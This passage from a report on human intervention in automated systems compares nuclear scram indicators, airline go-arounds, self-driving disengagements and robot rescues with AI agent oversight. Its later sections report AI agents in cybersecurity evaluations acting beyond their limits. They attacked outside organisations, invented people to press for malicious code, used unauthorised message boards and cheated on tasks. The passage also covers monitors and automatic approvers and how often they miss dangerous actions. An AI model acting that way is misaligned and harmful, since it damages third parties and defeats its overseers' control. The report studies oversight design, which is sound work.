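The trial could not show whether either indicator affects operators' behaviour. The NRC continued to assess the participating plants on the old indicator and set no thresholds for the new one, so their operators had as much reason to hold back as before. Eight scrams would also have been too few to reveal a change. Neither of the NRC's notices identifies a case of an operator withholding a scram. The industry's worry was plausible, but confirming it would require comparing how long operators took to scram a reactor after the first alarm at plants close to the threshold and at plants well below it.

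The trial did reveal a problem with a second indicator, which counted scrams in which the plant also lost its normal means of removing heat. The NRC expected about 2.4 such events at the participating plants in six months, based on past rates. Owners reported two under the trial's revised definition but none under the existing guidance, although both events should have counted under either. The NRC blamed the wording of the guidance and revised it. A low count of interventions can therefore mean that people disagree about what to report.

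The indicator that replaced this second one covers scrams "with complications", and the industry now wants to abolish it. Riti (2026) makes the case in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Four of the eight formal questions about indicators that owners have submitted since 2022 concerned this one. Riti argues that the NRC can safely drop it because the main indicator already includes every unplanned scram, manual or automatic. He mentions the old concern about operators' decisions only as history and does not ask the NRC to exclude manual scrams.

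The nuclear industry once objected to the full count but now uses it to support an argument. This may mean that operators never held back from scramming reactors, or only that the industry has other priorities in 2026. Operators and managers would also still face scrutiny if the NRC stopped publishing the number, because, according to Riti, NRC inspectors follow up every unplanned scram.

### Landings that pilots should abandon

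In a go-around, pilots break off a landing approach, climb away and usually try again. Airlines require a go-around when an approach is unstable, meaning the aircraft's speed, rate of descent, flight path, engine power or configuration is outside set limits. Crews typically check these limits at 1,000 or 500 feet above the airport, but an approach can also become unstable later.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that only around 3% of those lead to a go-around. Out of 100,000 approaches, about 4,000 would be unstable, and crews would continue all but about 120 of them.

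Newer sources suggest that little has changed. AIN's column *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) still gives a go-around rate of 3% to 5%, although it appears to rely on historical US data. *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing*, a safety notice issued by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) in August 2026, reports that crews are continuing more unstable approaches than before. According to AIN, the CAA's data for 2024 and 2025 show that continuing an unstable approach made an adverse event, such as a hard landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely.

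That is a relative risk, and most unstable approaches still end in an uneventful landing. The CAA calls the practice "insidious" because crews and airlines can take each safe landing as evidence that the margin was acceptable. If one unstable landing in 200 ended badly, a pilot who made 20 of them would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and might reasonably feel that the rule is too strict.

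The share of accidents that involve unstable approaches is uncertain. *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, lists them as a contributing factor in 26% of approach and landing accidents between 2016 and 2020. Older figures from the Flight Safety Foundation, which AIN cites, put the share at two-thirds.

### Why pilots land anyway

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), the Foundation's full report, describes a survey of 2,340 pilots from around the world. Each recalled either a recent go-around or a recent unstable approach that they had continued. Pilots who had experienced both in the previous five years, about half the sample, recalled one or the other, chosen at random. The two groups in the table therefore contain the same kinds of pilots.

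| | Recalled a go-around | Recalled continuing |
|---|---|---|
| How risky or unmanageable the approach seemed (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Confidence in flying a go-around (1 to 6) | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| Expected company support for a go-around (1 to 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Influence of company pressure to land (1 to 4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Influence of peer or professional pressure to land (1 to 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
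| Say their company reprimands go-arounds | 7% | 4% |
| Say their company reprimands unstable landings | 50% | 45% |

Only the differences in perceived risk and peer pressure were statistically reliable. Pilots who continued mostly expected their company to support a go-around and felt able to fly one, but the approach didn't seem dangerous to them. In the threshold model, they estimated a low probability of harm, and there is little sign that a company penalty had raised their threshold.

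Other people in the cockpit seem to have influenced pilots' decisions more than the company did. Of the pilots who abandoned the landing and went around, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who continued the approach. Those who continued were also more likely to feel that the crew wanted to land, and to be uncomfortable challenging a colleague or being challenged.

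The survey's weakness is that it randomised what pilots recalled, not what they had done, so some of the approaches they continued may really have been safer. A pilot who landed without trouble may also remember the approach as less alarming than it was. *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013), which reports the survey, found little sign of such rationalisation, because the reasons pilots gave in hindsight matched their accounts of the moment. But this is weak reassurance, since both came from the same pilots in the same survey, after the landing.

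Many pilots also disagree with the limits. Smith and colleagues gave 1,754 of them a hypothetical approach and asked when they would go around. At 1,000 feet, more than 80% saw no need to if the aircraft was 10 knots above its reference landing speed. At the same height, 30% to 40% would accept larger deviations from the flight path than industry standards allow, but only 10% would at 500 feet. Pilots who continued an unstable approach often regretted it later, and their companies had given them no clear criticism or support.

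Airlines may encourage this attitude without meaning to. Blajev and Curtis note that most policies require a go-around when an aircraft exceeds a single limit, while many airlines' monitoring programmes report an approach only when it exceeds more than one. Crews can reasonably conclude that management doesn't care about the milder cases. Many managers also don't know how often crews comply. Of the 128 managers in a companion survey, only 34 estimated the industry's compliance rate, and their average estimate was 20%, about seven times the real figure. More than a third of those surveyed did not agree that they debrief every crew that breaks the policy.

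### When stopping carries its own danger

Some of the pilots who landed may have been right, because a go-around carries risk. Blajev and Curtis report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Go-arounds are also rare. In data from almost 500,000 flights, crews went around, for any reason, on about one approach in 340. Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)*, a presentation on the airline's revised policy, calls the go-around the deadliest phase of flight by a factor of about 50 after normalisation.

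That factor compares phases of flight, while the CAA's figure compares unstable approaches with stable ones, so the two are not comparable. The right comparison is between going around and landing from the same unstable approach. The Foundation listed that comparison as future work in 2017, so airlines were enforcing a threshold without having measured where it should be. The Foundation proposed looser limits for low-risk approaches so that crews would not exchange a small danger for a larger one.

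Waiting seems to make a go-around more dangerous. Blajev and Curtis describe a review of 64 go-arounds from published accident and incident reports. Reviewers found that the decision to go around came late in 39% of the 18 high-risk cases and 8% of the 25 moderate-risk ones. The sample is small and not random, and difficult situations may have caused both the delay and the danger. Even so, the finding gives reason to doubt the simple threshold formula's assumption that the losses from stopping are the same whether it happens early or late. If a late stop is also harder to carry out, an operator who waits for more certainty may lose the chance to stop safely.

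In some of these delays, the captain was monitoring while the first officer flew, and trusted the first officer to stabilise the approach in time. By the time the captain took the controls, the situation had often become more complicated. The captain's trust in a competent colleague is enough to explain the delay, even without a penalty. An operator might similarly trust an agent that has usually recovered by itself.

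### Do no-fault policies work?

A no-fault go-around policy is an airline's promise not to blame a pilot for abandoning a landing. Blajev and Curtis recommend such policies, and so does AIN. Neither source compares how often crews went around before and after an airline introduced one, so neither shows how much the policy helps.

The survey suggests that it isn't enough. In every group of pilots, only 3% to 7% said their company reprimanded go-arounds. If fear of a reprimand were the main obstacle, pilots at the other companies should go around far more often than the industry's rate of about 3%. The comparison is rough, because the pilots who answered may not be typical and some may fear milder consequences than a reprimand. Not punishing go-arounds is also different from explicitly promising not to, but an airline that is already lenient probably has little to gain from putting that in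 writing.

Many industrial companies make a similar promise, called stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job that looks unsafe. The go-around figures suggest that to judge such a policy, a company needs to know how many unsafe jobs continued, as well as whether the policy exists and how few people the company has punished.

Blajev and Curtis want airlines to follow up every unstable approach that continues to a landing, without punishing the crew, and to set targets for compliance. According to an article by the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots currently expect no feedback either way when they ignore the policy. Slides on the website of ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, describe one airline that set such targets and investigated all continued unstable approaches between June 2013 and May 2015. Blajev and Curtis also heard, off the record, of a couple of airlines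 where compliance approaches 100%. They don't name the airlines or explain how the airlines achieved this, so the claim is hard to check, but it suggests that the 3% rate isn't inevitable.

The CAA also requires a reason for continuing an unstable approach. According to AIN, a captain may land from one only if a specific hazard, such as a fault in the aircraft, would make a go-around riskier. A tight schedule or busy airspace does not qualify. This reverses the usual paperwork for interventions, in which operators explain why they stopped.

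Both the CAA and the Foundation also want crews to rely less on judgement in the moment. Under the procedures they suggest, the monitoring pilot calls out "500, unstable" and the flying pilot has a set response. Blajev and Curtis think automatic alerts for unstable approaches could be the most effective remedy. If an alert shows that the approach is unstable, a junior first officer doesn't have to contradict a senior captain. That fits the survey's finding that prompts were much more common before go-arounds, though a crew that was already worried would also be more likely to speak up.

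### What carries over to AI agents

AI companies could use the nuclear indicator's method to count interventions without giving operators much reason to wait. A company could record every stop, whether an operator or an automatic control made it, and attach the total to the version of the agent. An operator would then gain nothing by waiting for an automatic control they expected to act. This works less well for agents than for reactors, because many agents have no automatic protection that reliably stops them when they do harm. If an operator let such an agent continue, there might be no stop to record.

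The company should also avoid setting a fixed number of stops that triggers a review of the operator or her team. The NRC uses thresholds to decide how to respond to plants, based on quarterly reports from their owners, but it also has inspectors to find out what happened. A company that copied the thresholds without the inspectors would know that a team had stopped its agent four times, but not whether the team should have stopped it ten times.

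Airlines can count missed go-arounds because they have written limits and flight recorders. Agents leave detailed logs, but a company would still have to define an unstable run. It might count a run as unstable if the agent uses an account outside its task or repeats a failed command five times, or if the agent's monitor goes down. The company could then calculate how often operators stepped in during unstable runs, and ask for a short explanation when they didn't. Pilots' reaction to limits they find unrealistic is a reason to start with a few criteria that operators accept.

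These measures should suit software better than aircraft in one respect. A go-around uses fuel, delays passengers and carries some danger, while briefly pausing software usually loses very little. But stopping an agent halfway through a change to a live database is more like a go-around.

Pilots are on the aircraft and share the harm if they are wrong, yet most still continue. An operator who watches an agent handle strangers' records has much less at stake and may have had far less training. She is therefore unlikely to be more careful than a pilot merely because nobody penalises her for stopping.

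The operator of an AI agent can practise stopping it more easily than a pilot can practise a go-around. According to Blajev and Curtis, a short-haul pilot flies a go-around once or twice a year and a long-haul pilot once every two or three years, so even experienced crews can find the manoeuvre unfamiliar. An operator could pause a working agent at the start of every shift, check what it was doing and let it carry on. She would then know how the control behaves, and her colleagues would be used to seeing the agent stop.

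## What happens in evaluations, where a stop can spoil the result

An evaluator wants to know what a system does when nobody helps it. If she stops a run early, she never finds out whether the system would have recovered. A clerk supervising a payment agent gains nothing by watching it make a mistake, but an evaluator may, so she has a reason to wait even if no rule penalises her for stopping.

Suppose an evaluator tests a delivery robot 100 times. It finishes 80 runs without trouble, but in the other 20 it heads for the edge of a loading dock and she stops it. Without her, it might have turned away every time or driven off every time, so its failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. She could have learned the exact figure by letting every run finish, but some robots might have broken. Statisticians call this problem censoring. It is worse than usual here because she stops the runs that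 look most dangerous, so the runs she lets finish are not a fair sample.

Stopping an evaluation loses information, and an organisation can reasonably count that loss when it sets the threshold for intervening. But the people who want the information may not be the ones at risk. Engineers who test a vehicle on a public road, for example, collect the data while cyclists share the risk, whereas on a closed track the engineers mostly risk their own equipment.

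### Test drivers who say they learned to wait

Some Tesla test drivers have described deliberately waiting to take over from the software. *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024) summarises Business Insider's interviews with nine current and former test drivers and three engineers. The drivers belonged to Project Rodeo, a group that tests the limits of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving software. Its "critical intervention" team let the software handle the whole drive and took over only to prevent a collision.

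John Bernal, a former test driver, said he was trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking hard. Another driver recalled that his car lunged towards a cyclist and came within three feet of him before he hit the brakes, and that the terrified cyclist jumped off his bike. The driver's trainer called the late reaction "perfect". Supervisors would tell drivers that they had taken over too soon, and even drivers on other teams felt they had to let risky situations continue in order to keep their jobs. Bernal said that nobody explicitly told him to break the law for the sake of data, but that his superiors strongly implied it.

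One former Autopilot engineer said the reason was that the engineers wanted to know what had led the car to its decision, and drivers who intervened too early hid the moment that would have explained it. Another compared an overcautious driver to a parent who never lets go of a child's bicycle, so the child never learns to ride. But a car's mistake is more likely than a child's fall to hurt other people.

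If these accounts are accurate, the drivers saw the danger, had a working brake and waited because of how their supervisors had trained and criticised them. This is much closer to hesitation caused by a rule than anything in the nuclear or airline records, though the pressure came from supervisors rather than a score. The accounts are limited as evidence because they rest on memory, most of the drivers were anonymous, and none includes how many seconds a driver waited.

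None of the nine drivers interviewed had been in a crash involving the software, but this is only mildly reassuring. Even if they were a random sample, this would be compatible with up to 28% of such drivers having had a crash. The episode with the cyclist would also count as a success if only crashes were counted as failures.

### California's disengagement reports

In road tests of automated vehicles, a disengagement is the switch from automated to manual driving. For about a decade, California required companies testing these vehicles on its roads to report disengagements every year. The former rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases where the technology failed or where safe operation required the test driver to take over.

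California's disengagement reports gave outsiders one of the few ways to compare companies, but critics thought they encouraged unsafe testing. Brad Templeton (2019) argued in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* that the reports pushed companies towards choices that might be unsafe, and that the state should have measured the safety of the tests instead of the quality of the prototypes.

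For example, a company whose cars drive 20,000 miles with 20 disengagements reports one per 1,000 miles. If its drivers had not taken over in ten borderline cases, it would report one per 2,000 miles with the same software. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will look worse than a less careful competitor. It will also look worse if it starts testing in heavy rain or on busier streets, though testing in harder conditions may be a sign of progress.

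Evidence that companies reported selectively or vaguely is easier to find than evidence that their drivers waited. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, welcomed the regulator's decision to demand more details on eight of the reports for 2017. Companies had explained disengagements with phrases such as "unwanted maneuver" and "perception discrepancies". The rule's wording also allowed selective reporting, because a company could decide after a drive that safety hadn't required the takeover.

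All of this happened after the driver had taken control, so it doesn't show that anyone took over late. It may even be evidence against delay, because a company that can leave an awkward takeover out of its report has less reason to discourage drivers from taking over.

The reports list only the takeovers that happened, so they are a poor source for finding ones that should have happened sooner. As with reactor scrams, that would require comparing response times between drivers whose takeovers counted in a public report and drivers whose takeovers didn't. No one has yet made that comparison, so the effect of this incentive on drivers' behaviour is unknown, though the incentive is real.

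### Why California dropped the reports

The companies' own objections were mostly about paperwork and validity. Draft rules would have required more data on disengagements and asked companies for their disengagement history when they applied for a permit. In response, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' association, called the application data burdensome and doubted that disengagements were a valid way to assess safety. According to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025), commenters on a later draft also complained that companies had to report too many routine takeovers with no bearing on safety.

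The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) agreed. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reported that the revised draft no longer required annual disengagement reports. The DMV adopted the new regulations on 28 April 2026, so the old requirement no longer stands, although the DMV is phasing in some provisions over several months.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report a takeover only when the test driver responds to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. The DMV wants the data to reflect actual performance rather than "conservative safety practices", so a company with cautious drivers should look no worse than others.

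The new rule removes the penalty for an unneeded takeover but still counts a takeover that follows a real failure. A driver who suspects a failure could therefore still wait to see whether the car recovers. The company also has to decide whether a failure occurred, so it could still report selectively, and an early takeover may leave little trace of the failure in the log.

Another new measure could instead encourage early takeovers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists hard braking among the events companies must report. A driver who takes over late is more likely to need to brake hard, so companies will have a reason to prefer early takeovers if the DMV counts braking by test drivers.

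### Sorting takeovers after the drive

Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), at the Technical University of Munich, counted disengagements differently in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous Driving System*. They tested a converted Volkswagen van on 26 rides over four days. It drove itself for 236 kilometres in ordinary traffic, with a safety driver on board and a remote operator who could also step in. There were 30 disengagements, or about one every eight kilometres. After the rides, an expert used the logs to sort each disengagement into one of five categories.

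| Category | What the expert concluded from the logs |
|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | An accident was highly probable without the takeover |
| Precautionary | The system misbehaved briefly but would probably have recovered |
| Regulatory violation | The takeover prevented a traffic offence but no immediate danger |
| Operational deadlock | The van had stopped safely but couldn't continue |
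| False positive | The van was driving safely and legally |

A plain count would give all of these events the same weight. In two cases, the van lost its steering connection mid-manoeuvre and nearly hit the edge of the road. In five others, a remote operator freed a van that had got stuck, for instance behind a parked car. A stuck van inconveniences passengers, but there is no reason to treat it as a near miss.

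Seegert and colleagues traced 12 of the 30 disengagements to perception, eight to planning and four to hardware or localisation. They attributed the other six to an overcautious driver and took these as a sign that the driver didn't trust the system. But six unneeded takeovers may not be many. A collision could kill someone, so a good driver should take over at a low enough level of risk that many takeovers turn out to be unneeded.

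The categories also depend on an expert's judgement of what would have happened next. The expert could study the van's internal data for as long as needed, while the driver had to decide from the view through the windscreen. A takeover judged unneeded from the log can still have been the right decision at the time. If a company used the "false positive" category to rank its drivers, it would bring back the pressure that the new Californian rule was meant to remove.

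### When a person rescues the robot

Engineers who train robots face the same scoring problem, usually with less danger to outsiders. Suppose a robot arm reaches for a cup and starts to lose its grip, so a person takes the controls and puts the cup on the shelf. An automatic check that covers only the shelf will record a success. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn in their review of robot learning, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, that even an automated check of a grasp can miss what it doesn't sense. Training can then reinforce the error, and the robot will act on it.

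Suppose the robot makes 100 attempts. It succeeds alone in 60 and fails in 15, and a person rescues the other 25. The robot's score depends heavily on how the engineers treat the rescues, and each scoring rule gives the person at the controls a different incentive.

| Treatment of the 25 rescues | Reported success rate | Incentive for a person who wants a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 85% | Rescue the robot whenever it might fail |
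| Count them as failures | 60% | Wait in case it recovers |
| Leave them out | 80% | Rescue it from every hard attempt |
| Report them separately | 60% to 85% | Little reason to rescue early or late |

Counting rescues as failures is a termination rule, and it affects the person's threshold for stepping in as such rules usually do. Leaving the rescues out lets a team improve its score by ending every attempt that goes badly, even though this method looks neutral. Only the fourth rule avoids assuming what would have happened without the rescue. The true rate without help must lie between 60% and 85%, and the engineers can narrow that range later.

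Scoring errors do more damage in training than in a published table. A robot's firm grasp might succeed nine times out of ten, and a quick, shaky one only four times out of ten. If a person rescues every shaky grasp and the engineers credit the robot with the result, the shaky grasp will appear to succeed every time. The robot will learn to prefer the shaky grasp, and the person will have to keep stepping in.

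The remedy is to split the attempt at the point where the person takes over. The robot's actions up to then remain its own, and the person's actions become examples for it to imitate. Luo and colleagues describe this use of interventions in interactive imitation learning, where an expert corrects the robot in situations that the robot itself has reached. They cite methods such as HG-DAgger (2019) and RECAP (2026). The robot can learn from a correction how to recover its grip without being credited with putting the cup on the shelf.

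The engineers still have to score what the robot did before the takeover. They could treat the takeover as a failure, as Wu and colleagues did in their driving simulation by subtracting points the moment a human took over. Or they could estimate how the attempt would have ended. Many training methods already include a "critic", a program that predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. If the robot has recovered from similar positions in four out of ten unaided attempts, the engineers can credit it with 0.4 of a success.

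This makes the score depend less on whether the person is cautious or patient, but the critic needs some unaided attempts to learn from. If the person always steps in when the grip slips, the critic has no data on how those attempts would have ended without help. Engineers can collect that data with plastic cups over a padded table, where nobody has a reason to step in.

### Did staff hesitate, or did they not know?

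In the summer of 2026, AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. In these evaluations, an agent tries to break into a computer system so that evaluators can learn how dangerous the agent might be. The evaluators wanted to see the models' full abilities, so they had disabled some safeguards and, like Tesla's engineers, had an interest in letting runs continue. The harm could fall on people who had nothing to do with the tests.

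AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which covers seven models and 122 runs, describes unsanctioned activity between 25 and 28 July that staff did not know about at the time. Agents took 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval, which a human maintainer refused.

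On 28 July, staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert about unusual data transfers, and ended all the runs within the hour. By then, agents had been active for up to three days without anyone noticing. Halving the response time would have shortened those three days by less than 1%. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and is now introducing it. It also admits that it was slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still acceptable as models became more capable. That was a mistake in planning the test, not a case of an operator watching a run go wrong and hoping it would recover.

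OpenAI's case is less clear, because its staff noticed parts of the problem several times. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report and the report's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response were not aware of the message board |
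| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Leaders had not yet understood how significant the message board was | Staff resumed the evaluations |
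| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI had not detected the attack on Hugging Face | The evaluations continued |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on internal accounts | Staff investigated and began to stop the evaluations |
| 20 July | Credentials found in the investigation linked the agents to the attack | Staff told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation from running |

OpenAI's staff appear not to have known about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI says it later found the link to its models and informed Hugging Face on the same day. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the attack*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Wall Street Journal report, could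 give the impression that the company had delayed sharing what it knew.

The decision of 27 June is different because staff had noticed something, traced it to a particular evaluation, and decided to let the run continue. OpenAI doesn't say why. The responders may have believed that the agents were still contained, or that odd behaviour was normal in a test of hacking skills, or they may have been reluctant to lose the run. Only the last would be the kind of hesitation that a termination rule produces, and nothing OpenAI has published shows that this was the reason. The company does say that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

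It is also doubtful that stopping that run alone would have prevented the attack. Staff intervened on 5 July but restarted the evaluations two days later, and the attack came from the later runs. A longer investigation before restarting would probably have mattered more than a quicker stop. On 27 June, staff could also have left the run going and cut its network access. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece about military systems, recommends that sort of response. It argues that an organisation that can't show an AI system is within its limits should reduce the system's permissions in proportion to the doubt.

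Outside reviewers are unlikely to settle the question soon. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, for an independent analysis. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excludes the decision of 27 June.

Less is known about Anthropic's case. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that Anthropic and OpenAI made their disclosures only days before AISI. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the breaches occurred in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Staff who believe that an agent is attacking a simulated company have no reason to stop it, so the misconfiguration could explain why nobody did. The long gap before the disclosure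 at the end of July is consistent with that explanation, but the disclosure date doesn't show when anyone first noticed the breaches, so the case isn't evidence for or against hesitation.

Eurasia Review reported that on 9 October, Anthropic described further unintended actions by its Claude models. In one case, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact. An action like this takes effect in a single step, so an evaluator can prevent it only by blocking it in advance.

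Of these incidents, only OpenAI's decision in June shows staff who had noticed a problem and chose not to stop a run. More often, nobody was watching closely enough. The wish for a clean measurement may have contributed, since evaluators remove safeguards that could change an agent's behaviour. But a monitor that silently alerts a person doesn't change the result of a test, so evaluators can keep it on when they switch off filters that would change the result by blocking the agent's actions. After the incident, OpenAI applied the automatic review system from its commercial products to recordings of the runs and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

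### Keeping the measurement without discouraging a stop

An evaluator who stops a run for safety should record it as a stop and report the number of stops alongside the successes and failures. Readers can then work out the best and worst possible scores, as with the robot's 60% to 85%. If the evaluator replaces the stopped run with a new one, she should keep the original in the record. Otherwise a team could stop every run that starts badly and publish only the replacements.

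To narrow the range, she can find out afterwards what would have happened. This is easiest with software, because engineers can often restore it to a saved state. She pauses the agent at the first sign of trouble, saves its state, and starts 20 copies in a sealed environment with imitation websites and accounts. If 12 copies return to the task without doing harm, her best estimate is that the agent would have recovered 60% of the time. With so few copies, the true figure could be anywhere between about 36% and 81%, but running more is fairly cheap.

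The copies may behave differently if they detect that the websites are imitations, or if the imitation replies differently than a real person would have. Similarly, engineers can load the recorded scene from a road test into a simulator and let the software drive on from the moment of the takeover, but they have to guess what the cyclist would have done. Seegert and colleagues found far more disengagements on the road than an earlier simulation study would have suggested. A simulated recovery is therefore weaker evidence than a real one, but simulation is still the better way to find out whether a car three feet from a cyclist would have recovered.

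Evaluators can also decide before the test which runs they will never need to stop. In a sealed environment with nothing valuable in it, they can let an agent finish however badly it behaves and learn how often it recovers. If the agent has access to the live internet, they would stop the run at the first sign that it had exceeded its limits. The decision has to depend on what the agent can actually reach, since OpenAI's evaluators also believed that their environment was isolated.

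Once an agent has gone beyond those limits, stopping it may do very little harm to the measurement. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack was meant to test whether models could find and exploit a software flaw by themselves. OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the correct answer through cheating and kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed they needed more, which did not improve their scores. OpenAI learned a lot from the extra days about how its models misbehave, but almost nothing about the skill it had set out to measure. A rule that voids a run as soon as the agent leaves the permitted task would remove much of the reason to let it finish.

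Impossible tasks make such runs more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in that evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. AISI found that a faulty prompt had led some of its agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the limits of the test. Evaluators could set a time limit for tasks that no model has solved, or give the agent a way to report that it is stuck and end the run without a penalty. The run would then end by design, so no operator would have to decide whether to spoil it by stopping it.

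Replay results should go to the engineers who work on the system. If 15 of the 20 copies recover, the engineers learn something about the agent, but the operator who stopped it did nothing wrong. Her manager should judge the stop by what was on her screen at the time, and should also check some runs that nobody stopped. In those runs, the manager should measure the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the end of the run, which would reveal a habit of waiting like the one Tesla's drivers described.

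## What usage records and incidents show about live operation

The evidence on live operation comes from companies' usage records, internal documents that reporters obtained, court filings and accounts of incidents. It includes a fair amount about how often people intervene but very little about how long they wait. When people use an agent for real work, nobody restores a saved copy afterwards to check whether a stop came in time.

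### How often people interrupt a coding agent

The largest set of records covers Claude Code. In its post on agent autonomy, Anthropic reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from about 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

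People who give the agent more freedom also interrupt it more. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in 100 turns. A new user refuses five of them at the prompt and interrupts the agent over the other five. An experienced user who has switched the prompts off interrupts nine times and misses one mistake, so she interrupts almost twice as often as the new user but corrects one fewer mistake.

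The change in settings probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If experience changed only the share of sessions without approvals, and all sessions were equally long, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in those sessions and 1% in the others to produce averages of 5% and 9%, which seems too wide a gap. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks and have a better sense of when to step in. Experienced users may also be unusual people, since the approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the post in February had averaged about five a day.

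The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical reading of the same numbers, concluding that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Even experienced users interrupt only 9% of turns, or about one in eleven. Anthropic later reported that each prompt sets off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. At that average, an experienced user interrupts roughly once every 110 actions.

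Many interruptions have little to do with harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. In another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. An organisation that treated every interruption as a sign of failure would count many ordinary exchanges as failures.

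Claude Code users face no formal penalty for interrupting the agent. They type a new instruction and it carries on. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so an interruption usually loses less than a minute of work. This makes the figures a useful baseline for workplaces where stopping an agent is more burdensome. Readers can't tell from the figures whether a penalty would change anything, because Anthropic had no group of users who faced one. They also can't tell whether the interruptions were timely, because Anthropic didn't report when each error began.

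A falling count of human interventions is hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent is a good reason to intervene less. But a manager at another company who saw only the falling count could not tell whether the agent had improved or staff had become more reluctant to intervene.

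### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve every action can become careless, even if refusing one has no downside for them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because attentive users would also accept 93% of the proposed actions if 93% were fine. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to plant bad actions among the prompts and compare how many of them users accept early and late in a session.

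Anthropic's remedy is to have another model handle most approvals. In auto mode, a quick filter checks any action that could do serious damage and errs on the side of blocking it. A slower check then examines only the actions the filter flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two checks together blocked 0.4%.

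The automatic approver also makes dangerous mistakes. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it approved 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Employees had refused some of these actions when asked to approve them, and others were discovered only afterwards, but Anthropic gives no figure for how many a human approver would miss. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure.

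Auto mode lets the run continue after it blocks an action, which is especially relevant to termination rules. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way. The software calls in a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and it ends the process if no human is available. Anthropic explains that wrongly blocking 0.4% of actions would be a serious problem if each mistake ended a session.

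The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a session has 40 actions and the approver wrongly blocks each with a probability of 0.4%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrong block is

$$1 - 0.996^{40} \approx 15\%$$

If every block ended the session, about one harmless session in seven would fail. The engineers would then be under pressure to make the approver more lenient, and it would miss more dangerous actions. Because a wrong block usually leads only to another attempt, they can keep the approver strict. For the same reason, a company could let a human operator block one action without ending the run.

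### Case managers who had to match an algorithm

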